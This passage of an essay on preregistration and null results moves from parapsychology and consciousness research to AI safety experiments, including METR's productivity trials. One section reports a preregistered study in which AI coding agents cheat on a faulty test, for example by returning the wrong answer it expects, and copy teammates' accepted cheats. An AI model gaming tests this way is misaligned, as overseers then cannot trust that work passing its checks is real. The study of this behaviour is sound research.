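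How a field defines its mission probably matters as well. Parapsychology is named after a question, so in principle its members could answer "no" and turn to related subjects, such as why people believe they have had psychic experiences. Some have done so. Susan Blackmore, who wrote for Johnson's journal, left psychic research after years of finding nothing. But when people like her leave, those who remain are more likely to be believers. Parapsychologists can also take pride in their methods, which gives them a good reason to publish a failed experiment and lets them feel that it was a success for the field. Schouten wrote that they might make up for their "suspicious subject matter" by setting better standards than other scientists.

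Also, nobody can close a scientific field. Evidence Action's leaders could end No Lean Season because they controlled its budget and could move its staff. Parapsychologists work at different institutions and have different funders, and each can decide to run one more study.

### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have tried a more demanding method called adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on a test before anyone runs it. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts act on one another as a whole, and in people it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part in this.

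Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the design, the predictions and how to interpret each outcome. A group with no commitment to either theory, the Cogitate Consortium, ran the experiment, recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds. It published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
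|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | The back of the brain | The front as well | Both, but the front revealed little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| When is the activity present? | For as long as the picture is visible | In bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Lasting activity at the back; almost no burst at the front when the picture disappeared |
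| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and the back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between the front and visual areas |

Each theory passed some tests and failed at least one that its supporters had considered important. Neither group gave up its theory. Both could point to the predictions that had succeeded and argue that a failure reflected the task or the measurements rather than the central idea.

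After the first results appeared in 2023, more than 100 outside researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested predictions about the brain that didn't really follow from the theory's core. If they were right, the core would not have been refuted even if every prediction had failed, so the theory's supporters had risked less than it seemed.

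The agreement still achieved a good deal. Both sides' failures appeared in the same article, and their supporters had already accepted that the tests were fair. Without the agreement, each side could have run its own experiment and published the parts that went well. Funders can encourage this kind of work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for the collaboration, also gave about $1.5 million for consciousness studies run as registered reports, according to its *A Grant-Making Program Using Registered Reports to Improve Rigor and Credibility*.

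The two sides had agreed what would count as a failed prediction, but not how many failed predictions, or which ones, would lead them to abandon a theory. Registered reports and reviewed registries have the same gap.

One supporter, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did concede in public. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness within 25 years. The collaboration presented its first results at a meeting in New York in June 2023, when the time was up. Koch admitted on stage that he had lost and handed over the wine, then offered to make the same bet for another 25 years.

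## AI safety experiments: preregistration so far

AI safety researchers don't seem to have a registry like the one in Edinburgh for parapsychologists. Aaron Scher considered the idea in an online post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, and decided it probably wasn't worth it. A few researchers have since fixed their plans or forecasts in advance, mostly to study how AI systems behave or how useful they are. It is hard to find a team that preregistered a test of its own safety method and then reported that the method had failed.

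### A registry linked to a journal

Scher proposed bringing registered reports to AI safety by linking a registry of protocols to a journal that welcomed null and negative results. Other groups could see what had already failed and avoid repeating it. No human could read thousands of small null results, but Scher thought automated researchers might, and could use them to forecast how an AI system will behave.

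One of Scher's objections was that a report of a failed technique is almost worthless unless readers trust the people who tried it. Redwood ran into this problem with its injury filter. The registry would therefore need reviewers, and the best reviewers might do more good by doing research. Companies would keep some of their work private. Researchers would have to write up failures for a journal that their colleagues might not respect, and the registry would be of little use unless many researchers took part.

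Some findings might also be dangerous to publish. Listing such research in the registry would draw attention to it, but if it were left out, a newcomer might notice the gap and fill it. Scher thought this argument was too broad, because it would count against any clear map of the field. But registering a study should not oblige researchers to publish a dangerous result, and those who registered a study and then withheld the result might already have revealed something.

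Scher concluded that the registry was not "a very good idea", given its costs and chances of success. Well-known researchers could instead encourage others to publish negative results, and somebody could offer small grants for writing them up.

Experience in other fields makes a registry look a little more practical and the grants less practical. Two people review the plans in the Edinburgh registry, but it had only 53 confirmatory studies in thirteen years. A single AI safety team might run that many experiments in a month. The economists whom Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues studied ignored offers of money but responded to a form that somebody had already filled in. An AI model could now draft such a form from a team's records, which would make failures easier to write up but not to check.

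### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR, the non-profit that assessed Anthropic's models, ran a randomised trial in 2025 to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It ran the trial partly because AI that speeds up programming could also speed up AI research.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

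| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the work | −24% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' estimates after the work | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

METR collected the forecasts beforehand, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected a slowdown. The tasks were also fixed in advance, so a developer with AI could not appear more productive by splitting one job into three.

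METR doesn't seem to have registered its analysis publicly, and the size of the slowdown it found depends on the analysis used. Dividing the average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while METR's main analysis, which allows for how long the developers expected each task to take, gives 19%. Becker and colleagues tried several other methods and found a slowdown each time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the 95% interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had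 held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

If ten tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI takes 10% off the time for seven of them and 60% off the other three, the true saving is 25%. If developers withhold the three tasks on which AI helps most from the trial, the measured saving will be 10%. Preregistration would not have solved this problem, because METR could have followed its plan exactly and still got the wrong answer.

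METR thought AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much. It then piloted a different design, which METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so people had less reason to refuse. But the design compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used only one task.

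METR noticed that its method had stopped working, said so publicly and tried another, all within about fifteen months of starting the second trial. It had other ways to study the same question, including surveys and tests of what AI can do alone, and its reputation did not depend on whether AI made programmers faster.

### Seventeen experiments on cheating

Vaid (2026) made much fuller use of preregistration in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The rules forbade tricks to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected.

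Before each of 17 experiments, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code, and gave an expected range for each result.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 4% of agents cheated after seeing only honest work, compared with 94% after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat gave only partial protection, because 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

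A surprising result in the series led to a registered test. In one experiment, a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate to copy. Vaid suspected that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and registered a new experiment to test this. Lone agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68.

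Vaid also reported several results that a researcher might have been tempted to leave out. One possible safeguard, a note in the shared record from an honest agent that had given up on the task, made almost no difference. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without it. A warning in the team's chat worked much better, cutting cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

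Outsiders cannot yet check the protocols, because Vaid stored them in the project's own files and plans to release them when a journal publishes the article. A public registry would have dated each one independently. Vaid planned the pooled analysis after running the experiments but before seeing any pooled result, and treats the separate registered tests as the stronger evidence.

The 20,111 agents are also a less varied sample than 20,111 people would be. About 80% were copies of a single OpenAI model, and most experiments used at most 20 problems. Running thousands of copies of one model measures that model precisely but gives little evidence about how a different one will behave. The main finding held for every OpenAI model that Vaid tried, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

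### Tests of a team's own method

Neither METR nor Vaid was testing a safety method of their own. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) comes closer, because it tests safety interventions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages. It reports that some interventions have the opposite effect in certain languages. The first of its four studies was exploratory. The researchers registered the other three on a public site, one of them between its exploratory and confirmatory stages.

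*Gubernaut* (2026) does test its creators' own invention, a controller meant to regulate something like emotion in AI agents, though this isn't clearly a safety method. The team set its criteria for success before every run, and says it never changed them after seeing the results and recorded the failures. It reports that its main test succeeded.

The clearest example of a team reporting disappointing results from its own safety method is still Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders, which was not preregistered. There may be preregistered examples that few people have seen. Without a shared registry, outsiders can't tell whether safety teams rarely run preregistered tests of their own methods or run them and don't report the failures.

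### Seeing the answer before registering

A psychologist who wants to try a second version of a study has to recruit more people, but an AI researcher can often run another version in seconds for a few pence. The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, draws the opposite conclusion, that preregistration is needed when cost no longer limits how many versions researchers try.

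Vaccaro demonstrated the danger by measuring anchoring in language models in 2,430 ways, varying the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers. Anchoring is the tendency for a number just seen to pull the next estimate towards it. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed with one another and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

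Registration does not help much if the team has already seen the answer. Suppose the lie-detector team has 20 versions of its detector, all useless, and tries each on the same 100 answers. Each version's score will average 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores will typically be about

50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%,

where 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. If the team now registers the winning version and runs it on the same 100 answers, it will probably get 59% again. On 100 new answers, it should expect 50%.

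Vaccaro proposes a registration form that asks how many versions of the instructions the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers could lie on the form, but that would be riskier than leaving out details nobody had asked for. Publishing the code doesn't replace the form, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show them the versions tried before it.

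Reviewing a registered report can take months, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones in the plan. *Gubernaut*, by contrast, locked the plan for its main test on 10 June 2026 and had the results the next day. *Alignment Backfire* had to update one of its registrations twice because it had substituted models. Companies can also change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version, the date of access and the full text of the instructions.

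Much safety research also starts without a definite hypothesis. DeepMind's team did not set out to discover that question marks were distorting its data. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the work exploratory, and would let them register a study in stages. For example, they could state in advance that they will switch to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot.

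### Held-out tests, outside teams and sealed predictions

The simplest protection is to reserve some tasks that the team has never used for the final test. Somebody outside the team should hold them, since a curious engineer could otherwise try them in a few minutes. A team could do the same with models by registering a prediction about the next model a particular company releases, which nobody on the team can test yet. The rapid replacement of models helps here, because it regularly supplies new tests.

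Vaid's results show how hard such a test can be to pass. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in a related OpenAI model. A prediction based on the first model would have been right about the direction of the change in the second but wrong about the level, and it would have failed completely for Claude Opus 5.5.

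A second team could also run the final test, as RDRS did when it took over the loans in Bangladesh. This is easier with AI experiments, because an outsider may be able to repeat one in a day rather than a year. But someone has to be assigned to do it. Vaccaro doubts that reviewers with deadlines will try alternative versions just because the code is available.

Sealed predictions suit research that a team cannot publish. The team writes down its prediction and calculates a hash of it with a standard program. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. The team publishes the hash with a date and keeps the text private. When it releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the prediction has not changed. This would partly address Scher's concern about dangerous findings, since a hash reveals nothing about the research.

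Sealing predictions leaves a loophole, because a team could seal one prediction that its method will work and another that it won't, then release only the one that turns out to be right. To prevent this, the team could agree to number its predictions and reveal all of them to a trusted outsider by a fixed date.

A predicted range is more useful than a yes-or-no prediction because readers can score it. If a team gives a 90% range for each of 17 experiments, about 15 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only eight do, the team understands its method less well than it thought, even if every experiment counted as a success.

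### Where to publish a null result

In early 2026, researchers announced a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment. They planned to pay reviewers and to publish a short guide with each paper, in which the reviewers would explain the paper's contribution and weaknesses. Such a guide could make null results much more useful, because the reviewers could say whether the method or its execution was more likely to blame.

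The journal was to concentrate at first on theory and on experiments that inform it. A reader asked whether it would accept papers based on their experimental design, before the results were known. One organiser, giving a personal view, thought this a low priority because theoretical work should suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics. The organisers also had no immediate plans to publish replications. They left the final decisions to an editorial board, and the organiser invited evidence that alignment research has a serious publication bias. That evidence will be hard to find without an archive of unpublished studies.

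Machine-learning conferences have hosted workshops on both null results and preregistration. The series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, which began in 2020, covers ideas that should have worked but didn't. A preregistration workshop ran at a computer-vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals for review before running their experiments. The preregistration workshops do not seem to have continued, perhaps because researchers had to wait for approval in a field where they worry about others publishing first.

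Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the main conferences add a track for refutations and critiques of published research. The track would give people more credit for showing that a well-known claim is wrong. It would suit results like DeepMind's, which challenged a popular method, but would do little for a team whose new method failed before anyone had heard of it.

Most AI researchers can still post null results on arXiv, a free preprint server. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month to cope with a surge in submissions that it linked to AI. The limit will not affect most null results, because few people write more than two papers a month without AI. But teams that use AI to run and write up many small experiments could exceed it, and a researcher who has three papers and can submit only two will probably hold back the null result. Teams can combine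 several failures in one paper or post them on their own websites. A registry that let researchers attach results to their original plans, as the Edinburgh one does, would spare them from writing a paper.
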